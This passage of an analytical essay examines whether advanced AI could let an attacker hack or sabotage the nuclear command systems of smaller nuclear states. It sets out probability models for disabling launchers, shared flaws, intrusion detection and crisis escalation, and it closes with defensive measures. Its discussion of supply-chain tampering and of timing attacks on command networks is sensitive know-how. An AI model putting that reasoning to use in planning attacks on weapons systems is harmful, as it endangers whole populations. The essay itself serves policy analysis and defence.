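A missile force is a harder target than pagers. Pagers receive messages from outside, so Israel could use a message to trigger the explosives, whereas a part inside a missile normally receives nothing until the crew prepares to fire. Missile engineers also test and inspect components much more thoroughly than most people examine a pager. Partial success was enough for Israel with the pagers and at Natanz, but it would not be enough to prevent nuclear retaliation.

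American and Israeli officials told reporters that Israel acted when it did partly because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. An attacker who had tampered with missile parts would face the same problem, and might have to use the sabotage early or lose it, whether or not there was a nuclear crisis.

Sanctions may make a state more vulnerable to sabotage. North Korea can't order sensors from a reputable manufacturer and check the paperwork, so it depends on smugglers and middlemen whom a foreign intelligence service might impersonate or recruit. One response is to make more parts at home. Lewis and his colleagues believe that computer-controlled machine tools have reduced North Korea's need for imported missile components. He suspects that the United States is therefore very interested in those tools, because a machine that cuts parts slightly wrong could spoil everything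 a factory produces.

### Stopping a launch and causing one

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead, and nobody died. India waited two days before announcing that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch. An inquiry later blamed officers for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them. The Indian Air Force eventually told a court in Delhi that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box.

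There is no evidence that a hacker was involved. The accident helps distinguish preventing a launch from causing one, which people often confuse when they talk about "hacking a missile". A saboteur can stop a missile by breaking any one of the many things that have to work, but has to do so on every missile that might be fired. Causing a launch requires meeting every condition for firing, but only on one missile. A larger force is therefore harder to disable, but it also gives an intruder more chances to cause a launch.

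In the Indian case, ordinary handling had left the missile with power and its connectors in place, so one more mistake was enough to launch it without an order from any leader. A nuclear missile should have more barriers, such as codes, a two-person rule, or a warhead kept in another building. Those barriers are forms of negative control, and they would not help against a saboteur who only wanted the missile to fail.

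An attacker trying to prevent retaliation still has to worry about causing a launch by mistake. The attacker would have to disable the same electronics that fire the missile, and might understand them imperfectly. A malware error at Natanz could at worst have broken the wrong centrifuge, but a similar error in a launch vehicle could send a missile towards a neighbour, who would have no way of knowing that it was an accident. Pakistan tracked the BrahMos on radar and did not retaliate, but it was not in a crisis with India at the time.

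### Left-of-launch policy in 2025 and 2026

US officials have talked openly about the general idea of stopping missiles before launch for more than a decade. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* quotes a 2014 memo in which the heads of the Army and Navy called for a missile defence strategy "incorporating 'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense". According to Task & Purpose, a senior Pentagon official told Congress in 2016 that efforts to deal with missiles before launch were under way. The first Trump administration's 2019 missile defence review went further and treated attacks on an enemy's missiles before launch as part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and measures such as hardening and dispersal. Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

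President Trump's executive order of January 2025 on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, kept the idea by calling for the means to defeat missile attacks before launch as well as in the first minutes of flight. The order did not specify how much of this would rely on cyber attack. In 2026, the clearest American action against missiles before launch was the bombing of Iran's launchers, which required no secret access to their electronics. The US government has not said whether it is still trying to sabotage North Korean missiles, or whether it uses AI to do so.

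More is public about AI that tries to predict launches. An attacker who wants to act just before a launch has to know when it will happen. According to the New Republic, Rhombus Power, an American company with a $200 million Air Force contract, sells software for such forecasts. In 2024 a trade publication said the company tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Rhombus also says it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by recognizing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

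The New Republic calls the Obama-era sabotage of North Korean tests effective without mentioning the doubts about it. It also reports that one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. These totals do not show how many of the predictions concerned missiles, or how often the software forecast a launch that did not happen. A false forecast would do little harm if it led only to closer surveillance, but it could start a war if a president used it to justify attacking first.

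## Whether an attacker could be sure enough to act

A cyber attack that is very likely to disable any given weapon can still leave a high chance of retaliation, because the attacker has to stop every weapon. Suppose a small nuclear state has 20 mobile launchers with one missile each, and the attack has a 95% chance of disabling each launcher. "Disabling" covers anything that keeps the missile from leaving, such as a launch order that never arrives or a launch computer that stops working. If the launchers fail independently, the chance that none fires is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. There is a 38% chance that exactly one fires and a 26% chance that two or more do.

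For a 90% chance of no retaliation, the attacker's failure rate for each launcher would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 190. For a 99% chance, it would have to fall to about one in 2,000. These probabilities are invented, since no government publishes real ones, but they show how fast the required reliability rises.

### When launchers share a flaw

The launchers may not fail independently. A common-cause failure, such as a flaw in the headquarters computer that sends their orders, could stop all 20. Regulators have used probability models since the 1970s to estimate the risk of nuclear power plant accidents. Smith (2024) lists common-cause failures among the problems that later studies added to such models.

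Let *c* be the probability that an attack through a shared flaw disables every launcher. If it fails, the attacker still has a separate chance *p* against each of the *n* launchers. The chance that none fires is then:

P = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

The table shows the result when *p* is 0.95.

| Launchers | No shared flaw | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 84% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 55% | 94% |
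| 100 | 0.6% | 30% | 90% |

Building more launchers protects a state well against separate attacks on each launcher but hardly at all against a reliable attack on a shared flaw. With 20 launchers, an attacker could reach a 90% chance of no retaliation if *c* were about 0.84. One exploit that works 84% of the time may be easier to build than 20 that each work 99.5% of the time, so the attacker would probably look for shared flaws first.

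Schneider considers the most dangerous case to be a flaw inside the weapons themselves, such as one in a computer chip that many of them contain. An attacker with lasting access to such a flaw might be confident enough to risk a first strike. But infiltrating the supply chain takes many years, and the attacker would have to repeat the work for each type of weapon.

A high value of *c* also requires four conditions to hold. The flaw must still exist on the day of the attack, the attack must start on time, it must reach every launcher before crews switch to a backup, and the crews must not already have permission to fire. Some Iranian units apparently had such permission in 2026. If each condition had a 95% chance of holding, *c* would be only 0.81.

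### One submarine on patrol

If the state also has a missile submarine at sea, the attacker has to stop both the submarine and the 20 launchers. If the two attacks are independent, their chances of success multiply, so a 94% chance against the launchers and a 50% chance against the submarine give a 47% chance of no retaliation. Even a perfect attack on the launchers could not raise that above 50%. A flaw in the launch vehicles is unlikely to affect the submarine, which has different equipment, but a flaw at the headquarters that sends orders to both could delay both.

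Britain normally relies on a single submarine, so an attacker with a 95% chance of stopping it would have the same chance of avoiding retaliation, compared with 36% against 20 launchers. But blocking London's messages would not give the attacker those odds, because the crew could still open the prime minister's letter and fire. The attacker would have to find and sink the submarine, or bet that the letter forbids retaliation.

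An attacker would also suffer more from being wrong about a submarine than about a launcher, because one surviving launcher fires one missile, while a submarine can fire several. Britain said in 2010 that each of its submarines would carry up to 40 warheads on no more than eight missiles, though it no longer publishes such figures.

### Shooting down the survivors

An attacker with missile defences can tolerate some failures in the cyber attack. If interceptors stop 80% of the missiles that are launched, again independently, each of the 20 launchers has a 1% chance of landing a missile on its target (0.05 × 0.2), and the chance that none arrives is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Without the cyber attack, the same interceptors would have about a 1% chance of stopping all 20 missiles. Neither method is close to adequate alone, but together they give the attacker better odds than many leaders might expect.

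In a separate, longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that missile defence is what makes a disarming attack viable. He puts the current American force at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. Firing two at each missile would stop about 80% of the missiles if interceptor failures were independent, so the assumed rate is not absurd against a handful of missiles.

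However, interceptors can also share flaws. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016) calculates that a defence with a 95% chance of stopping each of five warheads still has a 23% chance of letting at least one through. It also warns that one faulty component might fail in every interceptor, or that an enemy's countermeasures might confuse the whole defence. A one-in-five chance of such a complete failure would reduce the attacker's 82% to 73%.

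*A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (Wilkening, 2000) separates the chance that an interceptor destroys a warhead from the chance that the defence detects, tracks and correctly identifies it. Firing more interceptors does not help against a warhead that the sensors have missed.

A submarine would be much harder to defend against, because all its missiles survive together. Interceptors that stop 80% of missiles have only a 17% chance of stopping all eight. Catching missiles soon after launch, before they release decoys, would take a huge number of interceptors in orbit, because most would be over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors.

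### Buying time for other weapons

A cyber attack only has to disable a launcher temporarily if a bomb will destroy it soon afterwards. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes this point about attacks on NC3 in general. If an attacker could block decisions for minutes or hours, it would no longer have to hit everything at the same moment. Temporary disruption is also easier to achieve than lasting disruption, so it may be the most useful thing an intrusion could do.

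A delay of a few minutes would help an attacker most against weapons at known sites, such as aircraft on runways and mobile launchers in their garrisons. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired on a low trajectory from submarines near the coast could reach even inland targets in about ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Jamming and cyber attacks could add to the delay. He guesses, very roughly, that killing the leaders would add another ten minutes while authority passed to a successor.

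He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because only the submarines at sea are hidden then. This reasoning applies strongly to Pakistan and North Korea, which probably keep their warheads in storage.

Once launchers have dispersed, the attacker needs much longer to destroy them. Suppose that in each hour of a communications blackout, every surviving hidden launcher has a 50% chance of being found and destroyed. The table shows the chance that all 20 have been destroyed by the time communications return.

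| Length of blackout | Chance that no launcher is left |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 1 in a million |
| 4 hours | 28% |
| 6 hours | 73% |
| 8 hours | 92% |

Destroying half the launchers every hour would be very fast. Israel's claim to have disabled 70% of Iran's launchers by the sixteenth day of the 2026 war implies that the number of working launchers halved about every nine days. At that rate, the eight halvings in the bottom row would take more than two months. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons could go faster. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most public studies assume the attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, and AI could greatly reduce that area by sorting through satellite images and intercepted signals.

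The attacker therefore has to time the cyber attack carefully. If it begins too early and someone notices, the target state may disperse its launchers before any missiles arrive, but if it begins too late, the launch order may already have gone out.

### How much certainty a leader would want

A leader who thinks that losing even one city is unacceptable will care most about the chance that an attack would prevent all retaliation. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic specialists take roughly this view. The rival approach, damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. By their standard, an attack that cut the expected number of missiles fired from 20 to one would be very valuable, even though some retaliation would probably still follow.

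How certain a leader needs to be also depends on what they expect to happen without an attack. Suppose, as a very crude comparison, that the leader considers only the expected number of enemy missiles. If attacking leads to one on average, and waiting risks the enemy launching all 20, attacking gives the lower number once the chance of that launch exceeds 5%. This leaves out the people the attack would kill and the possibility that every estimate is wrong, but it helps explain why a cyber weapon that nobody would rely on in peacetime could become tempting in a severe crisis.

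Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's assessment of where all of China's nuclear weapons were, let alone launch hundreds of warheads based on it. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not fully exploit its early nuclear monopoly, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate a first strike. However, the need for certainty would not restrain a leader who wrongly felt certain. Schneider cites war-game research suggesting that cyber exploits can make players overconfident, which is especially dangerous when the target is a second-strike force.

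### Well-defended networks

This arithmetic assumes that the attacker knows *p* and *c*. Winter-Levy and Lalwani give three reasons why good estimates would be hard to get: states defend their NC3 networks unusually well, they may detect an intruder, and the attacker cannot rehearse on the real target.

Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to use several networks with different software, protected by their own defensive AI. A large AI lead would probably weaken this obstacle more than any other. Pimpale argues that AI affects cyber operations most directly because they consist almost entirely of software and intelligence work. He thinks the old software in NC3 systems almost certainly contains many flaws, and Winter-Levy agrees that flaws almost certainly exist. If the attacker's models could find flaws that the defender's models missed, the defender might search thoroughly and still be exposed.

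An attacker who finds flaws in every known network still can't be sure that no other networks exist. The attacker could disable the satellite link, the radio transmitters and the cables, and then discover that commanders had arranged to send the order by courier. AI could find evidence of such an arrangement if it appeared in intercepted messages or stolen documents, but there would be much less evidence to find if a few officers had agreed on it in person.

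### Access that the defender may detect

Suppose the defender has a 3% chance each month of discovering an intrusion prepared in peacetime. A single intrusion then has a 48% chance of staying hidden for two years. If the attack depends on five separate intrusions, the chance that all five stay hidden that long is about 3%.

AI could improve these odds without making the intruder any stealthier, which matters because recent models have improved much more at exploiting flaws than at evading detection. If AI cut preparation from two years to three months, the chance that all five intrusions stayed hidden would rise to 63%. The attacker would still have a 37% chance of losing at least one way in.

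A defender who found the malware could quietly disable it and leave it in place, so that the attacker kept relying on it. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Ed Geist, who has argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset its benefits for surveillance. An attacker with the better AI might see through some deceptions but could not easily tell how many it had missed.

### An attack without a rehearsal

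Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could not test its malware on the real networks, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to test it on a virtual or physical copy, which would only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

A better AI could run more simulated tests of an attack, but the results would only describe the simulation. To be 95% confident that an attack disables a launcher with a probability of at least 0.995, an attacker would need about 600 successes in a row. Nobody could run that many tests secretly on a real nuclear force, but a computer could run them on a simulated one. If there were a 20% chance that the simulation differed from the real system in some way that ruined the attack, no number of simulated successes could raise the attacker's confidence that the attack would work above 80%.

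AI could reduce that 20%. Besides helping to copy stolen software, it could test an attack on thousands of possible versions of the parts the attacker had never seen. An attack that worked on nearly all of them would deserve more confidence than one designed for a single guess, so advanced AI would probably make the testing problem smaller. It would not eliminate the problem, because all the versions might share the same wrong assumption.

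Even the owner of a weapon can miss a fault present in every copy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes an American interceptor that failed a test in 2013, reportedly because of a battery problem. The problem was apparently common to every interceptor of both types then in service, but earlier tests had not revealed it because they were less demanding. The US Missile Defense Agency had the designs, the hardware and the freedom to test openly, none of which a foreign attacker would have.

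Small errors in the estimates also have large effects. Suppose the attacker believes that *p* is 0.95, but the true value could equally well be 0.91 or 0.99. With 20 launchers and no shared flaw, the chance that none fires would be 15% or 82%.

Some of the uncertainty is about people's decisions. A perfect copy of Britain's communications network would not contain the prime minister's letter, and a copy of North Korea's would not show whether officers would carry out the "automatic" strike that its law requires. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that very advanced AI will be extremely persuasive, but that leaders with their own AI advisers will resist manipulation. Small states with weaker AI might be less able to resist.

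### A sudden advance

The obstacles look weaker if AI improves so quickly that the target has no time to adapt. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a usable military advantage with how fast other states can adjust their forces. If the advantage comes first, the target is vulnerable until it catches up. He thinks the danger is greater when rivals cannot see the advance. They would notice a state filling the ocean with sensors, but not a sudden improvement in how it analyzed intelligence it had already collected. A new ability to find software flaws could be just as invisible.

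Such a period of vulnerability has a historical precedent. The United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. Pimpale quotes an American admiral from the mid-1980s who felt "very comfortable" that his fleet could do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. Winter-Levy says that the advantage was never great enough for a splendid first strike, and the United States did not attempt one.

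An essay from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, argues that decisive leads in finding hidden nuclear forces may be brief and hard to recognize at the time. American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic bomb test in 1949, but some senior American officials doubted the evidence. There would be no comparable evidence if one country's AI passed an important threshold.

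A sudden advance would also leave the attacker short of time. The attacker would have a powerful new tool but little experience of how it failed, and its armed forces would still have to plan and coordinate thousands of steps. If it waited to gain that experience, the target could use that time to replace equipment or change procedures. The attacker would be in the strongest position if it could learn quickly while keeping the advance secret from its rivals, which is possible but requires more than better AI.

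### Could a large AI lead be enough?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, leave open whether an attacker could be sure enough to act. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that nuclear weapons are simple devices with no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly, but that an advanced AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. They warn against both underrating AI and assuming it could do anything. This caution is sensible, but it gives a government little idea of how large a lead in AI would be dangerous.

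Pimpale argues more definitely that a large lead could defeat deterrence, but his case relies mainly on hardware. He thinks hackers are unlikely to disable a launch-on-warning system outright, and expects AI-discovered flaws to confuse or delay it instead. In his longer essay, he calls cyber attack the "hardest to guarantee" of the ways to slow a response. He predicts mainly that AI will make satellites, underwater drones and interceptors much cheaper. He estimates that a country could be ready for a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

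His cost argument is weaker than it appears. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold saving, but the article predicts that AI could cut military costs by a factor of ten, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

A favorable cost ratio also protects Russia better than it protects a small nuclear state. A rich attacker might accept paying ten times as much as North Korea for each missile it stopped, because North Korea has so few. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that even a large lead probably would not make the United States certain enough to attack China, but that smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads, less varied forces and greater dependence on other countries. In the probability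 model, an attacker with a 95% chance of stopping each launcher has a 77% chance of stopping all of them if there are five, compared with 36% if there are 20.

None of the three works argues that hacking NC3 alone would prevent retaliation. They mainly disagree with Winter-Levy and Lalwani about whether a cyber delay, better surveillance and missile defence could together become reliable before the target adapted. Pimpale mostly leaves out the six smaller nuclear states, arguing that an attacker would use largely the same tactics against them. That may be true of finding and bombing launchers, but it is less convincing for NC3 because the six command systems differ so much.

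## How a threatened nuclear state might respond

Leaders who suspect an intruder in their NC3 might back down, repair the network, hand launch authority to subordinates, or fire while they still can. An intrusion may also go unnoticed and so draw no response. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this kind is the most dangerous in a crisis.

### An advantage nobody can mention

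Their argument begins with the claim that two rivals can usually find a settlement both prefer to fighting, provided they roughly agree on how a war would go. Nuclear weapons help them agree, because a state can display its missiles without making them much less useful. An enemy who knows all about them still has little chance of stopping every one. The Soviet Union, for example, paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe its bases.

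Cyber access loses most of its value when the victim learns of it. The flaws that Stuxnet exploited were patched within weeks of its discovery. An attacker that has secretly disabled a rival's NC3 therefore can't reveal its advantage without losing most of it. In a crisis, neither side sees a need to back down, because the attacker expects little or no retaliation and the target believes its weapons still work. The risk of war grows as each waits for the other to give way.

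Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose the attacker values the disputed issue at 50 units and expects to lose 1,000 units in a war if the target retaliates, or 100 if it cannot. Without a cyber weapon, the attacker should give way once the risk of war passes 5% (50 ÷ 1,000). With a weapon it thinks is 90% likely to prevent retaliation, its expected loss from war falls to 190 units, and it can stand firm until the risk reaches 26% (50 ÷ 190). The target, unaware of the weapon, may push the risk to 10%, expecting the attacker to give way.

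The argument holds only if the attacker is confident in its access, since an attacker with doubts has less reason to stand firm. It also applies imperfectly to small nuclear states, which reveal much less than the Soviet Union did. But these states still need others to believe that some of their weapons would survive and fire, and a secret intrusion could make that belief false without changing anything outsiders can see.

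Gartzke and Lindsay expect the danger to be greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state has the skill to break into the weak state's systems, and the weak state is less likely to notice. The weak state's small arsenal also makes it more plausible that a surprise attack would limit the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay think India and Pakistan may each be tempted by the other's poor defences but may lack the skill to exploit them.

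### Using the access as a threat

An attacker could try to end the stand-off by revealing the intrusion and demanding concessions. But any proof detailed enough to convince the target also shows it what to repair, while a vague claim sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for exceptions, such as an implant in hardware that engineers can't easily reach. The attacker might also have several ways in and reveal only one.

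How much the target could repair in time would depend on the type of intrusion. Reconfiguring a network might take days, while replacing a compromised chip in every missile could take months or years. In the meantime, leaders could send orders by hand or give crews launch authority in advance, even if nobody ever found the malware.

The attacker's leverage would therefore be brief, and the target could go back on any bargain once its links were working again. To get concessions in time, the attacker would probably need forces visibly ready to strike, which might convince the target that an attack was coming anyway. Repairing the links would not restore trust, because the target would now know that its opponent had been preparing to disable its deterrent.

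A threat might also work without any intrusion. The attacker could claim access it did not have, or the target's own monitoring could raise a false alarm. A state with few cyber specialists would find it hard to tell whether the claim or alarm was false.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

Schneider distinguishes three routes to nuclear use:

- **Deliberate:** leaders use nuclear weapons as part of a strategy, perhaps to avoid defeat, to coerce an opponent, or to strike before they lose the ability.
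- **Inadvertent:** a conventional war has effects that nobody planned, and these lead a state to use nuclear weapons. For example, it may mistake conventional bombing for the start of an attack on its nuclear force.
- **Accidental:** a weapon is fired although the state never decided to use it, perhaps because a crew misunderstood an order or a safety mechanism failed.

She links these routes to the structure of the command network. A centralized network sends everything through a few large hubs with few paths between them, while a dispersed one has many small nodes and many paths. Either kind can be entangled (shared by nuclear and conventional forces) or separate.

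| | Centralized network | Dispersed network |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Separate** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resistant to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

If a network is centralized and separate from conventional forces, an attacker can be fairly sure of what it is hitting and of causing widespread damage, which makes striking first more attractive. If conventional forces share the central hubs, an opponent in a conventional war has good reason to attack them and may cripple the nuclear force unintentionally. A dispersed, entangled network has no single target of such value, but its complexity makes the effects of an attack harder for its own operators to predict or understand.

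Schneider derives these rankings from network theory rather than past cases, and "highest" means only highest among the boxes in the table. Small states probably belong mostly in the left-hand column, because they have few command posts. Britain seems closest to the "deliberate" box, since it is the only nuclear state whose delivery systems carry only nuclear weapons. But a British submarine could still retaliate after London's hubs failed, so Britain has little reason to fire early. The table leaves out such arrangements, which let a force act without its network.

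### Why spying can look like an attack

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes how a conventional war could turn nuclear when the same sensors and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In what he calls "misinterpreted warning", one side attacks a warning satellite or radar to help its conventional forces, and the other concludes that a nuclear strike is coming. He also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a state that hopes to destroy enemy nuclear weapons in a war fears that losing its sensors will end its chance to do so. He wrote mainly about the United States, Russia and China. Among the smaller nuclear states, the damage-limitation problem may matter most to India, which he thinks may be moving towards a strategy of destroying enemy nuclear weapons.

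*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes other ways that cyber operations can lead to mistakes. Malware meant for a conventional system could spread to a nuclear one. A state could also blame the wrong party for an intrusion. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had entered its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States.

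Spying is also easy to mistake for an attack. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, explain that a state has to prepare most serious cyber attacks inside the opponent's network, whereas it can develop a cruise missile at home. Spies break into networks in much the same way, and an intruder can switch from spying to sabotage without any outward sign. There is some evidence that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 first broke in to spy.

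Defenders can look for clues, such as when the intruder arrived or how often the malware communicates, but none is conclusive. They are also more likely to find an intrusion during a crisis, because they search hardest then. They might therefore discover an intruder who had been there for years just when the discovery is most dangerous.

Even proof that the intruder was only spying might not reassure a small state. Acton points out that the stolen information could still help an attacker, and that the target would learn from the discovery that at least some of its defences had failed.

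### The pressure to fire before losing control

The fear that a state will use its nuclear weapons rather than lose them is older than cyber operations. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes a 1987 warning by Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, that the superpowers could become so afraid for their command systems that they "take seriously the need to strike first".

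This pressure could lead to a launch only if leaders believed that an attack was coming, that they would soon be unable to respond, and that their weapons still worked. They would also have to prefer firing first to waiting, even though a small state that fired first at a much stronger one would probably be destroyed. Acton therefore thinks a frightened state would be more likely to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, to terrify its opponent into backing down, than to try to disarm that opponent. It might also go no further than threatening nuclear use or dispersing its launchers, though these steps could make nuclear use more likely later.

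*Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (Cimbala, 2022) suggests that states with smaller forces may be more inclined to strike first because they have more reason to fear losing everything. Schneider thinks North Korea would need only "a small nudge" about the vulnerability of its command system. North Korean law already permits a first strike if an attack seems near. But nobody outside North Korea knows how Kim would weigh that fear against the near certainty of American retaliation.

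Fear of a cyber attack is harder to dispel than fear of a missile attack. A missile warning is shown to be false when nothing lands, but a state might not discover a well-hidden cyber attack until it tried to launch. Acton argues that a state could therefore raise a false alarm simply because it believed its opponent was very skilled. Staff might also blame an ordinary fault on hackers, especially if the staff would otherwise be held responsible. A rival's large and well-publicized lead in AI could strengthen such suspicions even if the rival had never entered the network.

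A state that does not want to strike first can make it easier to retaliate. According to Acton, it might remove coded locks because hackers could use them to block a valid order. It might also pre-delegate launch authority to the many junior officers who can give an order without electronic communications. Either step would protect the state's ability to retaliate but weaken negative control. Acton cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who found that the officers he interviewed tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack. If such officers had authority to launch, they might start a nuclear war because of a broken radio link.

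### A war game with 580 players

Schneider and colleagues tested some of these fears in a war game run between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state facing an equally strong rival. In the first scenario, the rival took over a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly gave teams a cyber weapon against the rival's NC3, a known weakness in their own NC3, both, or neither. They described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical words, saying that an attack would probably succeed and would prevent nuclear launches for an unknown time.

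| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyber attack on NC3, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups combined | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups combined | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. About eight of the 97 teams in the second did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the weapon had made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from the groups that had it would be about 0.4%. The other differences are less certain. The difference between 21% and 11% amounts to about two teams, and the difference in nuclear alerts could easily be due to chance.

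Players were much more confident in the cyber weapon than worried about the weakness. Just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon put one in their plans anyway. Many players thought a cyber attack on NC3 was less likely than other attacks to cause escalation because it was covert. Their most common reason for using it was to limit the rival's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and 19 teams combined it with other attacks on the rival's nuclear force. One team planned to attack the rival's NC3, tell the rival about the attack, and give it three hours to withdraw, an approach that Gartzke and Lindsay consider very risky.

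Teams with a weakness in their own NC3 did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted their weapons would work. No team cited fear about its own NC3 in its written plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

Some of these teams turned to pre-delegation or automatic launch, which could be dangerous later. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and to tell its rival about the plan. Under such a plan, an intruder who cut NC3 links to prevent a launch could trigger nuclear retaliation.

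Being vulnerable did not restrain teams from attacking for long. In the first scenario, teams that had the weapon used it about half as often if they were also vulnerable, but by the second scenario this difference had disappeared.

The game has important limits as a guide to how small nuclear states might respond. The two sides were equally strong, and each had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Teams wrote a single plan for each scenario, and no opponent responded to it. About 71% of the players were American. Three teams played in Bangkok after a meeting of Indian and Pakistani experts, but they played only the first scenario. In surveys, at least 40% of players said they would have done more in cyberspace if the rival had been stronger or weaker than they were.

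Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon in their game unrealistically effective. They thought such a weapon was unlikely to exist unless the target had a highly centralized NC3 with very few backups. Some small states may be closer to that description than the United States is, so the game's worst case may be less far-fetched for them.

### Whether past restraint would last

Cyber attacks have rarely caused escalation. Buchanan and Cunningham report that studies of real incidents, surveys and simulations find little connection between the two, in peacetime or in war. The usual explanation is that most attacks do too little damage to justify a violent response. Secrecy and the lack of bloodshed may also make it easier for leaders to hold back.

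This is good evidence about attacks on banks, power grids and government networks, but weaker evidence about an attack that could leave a state without a deterrent. Buchanan and Cunningham note that no military crisis between great powers had occurred in the previous two decades, and that surveys and simulations cannot easily reproduce one. Although Gartzke and Lindsay are generally sceptical of warnings about cyber war, they call attacks on NC3 "a big exception".

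In two closer cases, small nuclear states did not use nuclear weapons. North Korea reportedly suspected in 2016 that its missiles had been sabotaged, and India struck Pakistani bases in May 2025. A small nuclear state can therefore tolerate a suspected or even an obvious attack on part of its force. But the suspected sabotage affected peacetime missile tests, and Pakistan had no clear sign that India was trying to disarm it. Neither country's leaders had strong reason to think they were about to lose their whole deterrent.

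## What smaller states can do to protect their systems

A small nuclear state does not need its rival's agreement to make its command system harder to break. Most of the useful measures are older than modern AI, and some do not need a computer. Each stops certain attacks, but also costs money, slows the system or weakens control.

### Different routes instead of more copies

A state that sends launch orders by cable, satellite and several kinds of radio can still get them through when jamming, bombing or hacking affects only one of these channels. It has to pay for more equipment and training, however, and protect codes at more sites. Schneider adds that leaders find it harder to control a force with more varied weapons and pathways.

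Extra routes help much less if they are copies of each other. Suppose a state has three identical radio links, and an attack on any one of them has a 20% chance of success. If the links failed independently, an attacker would break all three only 0.8% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that the attacker knows a flaw in the encryption device they all use, the chance of losing every link rises to 10.7%. Adding three more identical links would lower that chance only to 10.0%. Adding one link with a different encryption device would lower it to 2.1%, even if that link were no more secure than the others.

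Identical backup systems protect against bombs and breakdowns, which usually affect one site at a time, but they can share flaws that a cyberattack could exploit. Equipment from a second manufacturer may contain the same chips or software. Even programs written separately can fail together. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. A poor state might therefore gain more from a different method, such as a courier with a sealed order, than from a second brand of computer.

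### One-way links

Staff at an air-gapped site still have to move data in or out, and a one-way link lets them do some of this safely. In a common design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data cannot travel back.

If a command post sends orders to a radio station over a one-way link, an intruder at the station cannot use the link to reach the command post. But the command post also gets no confirmation that its messages arrived, so it has to repeat each one. Engineers have to visit the station to repair or update anything.

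A one-way link doesn't check the data it lets through. A link from a radar to a warning centre would stop an intruder at the centre from tampering with the radar, but it would still deliver false radar data or a malicious file to the centre. It also wouldn't protect either system from a contractor's infected laptop plugged directly into it.

### Simple equipment and paper codes

Mechanical switches, hand-operated radios and older guidance systems have no software for an attacker to alter, even with advanced AI. Schneider notes that weapons navigating only by their own instruments avoid interference with outside signals but may lose some precision and control.

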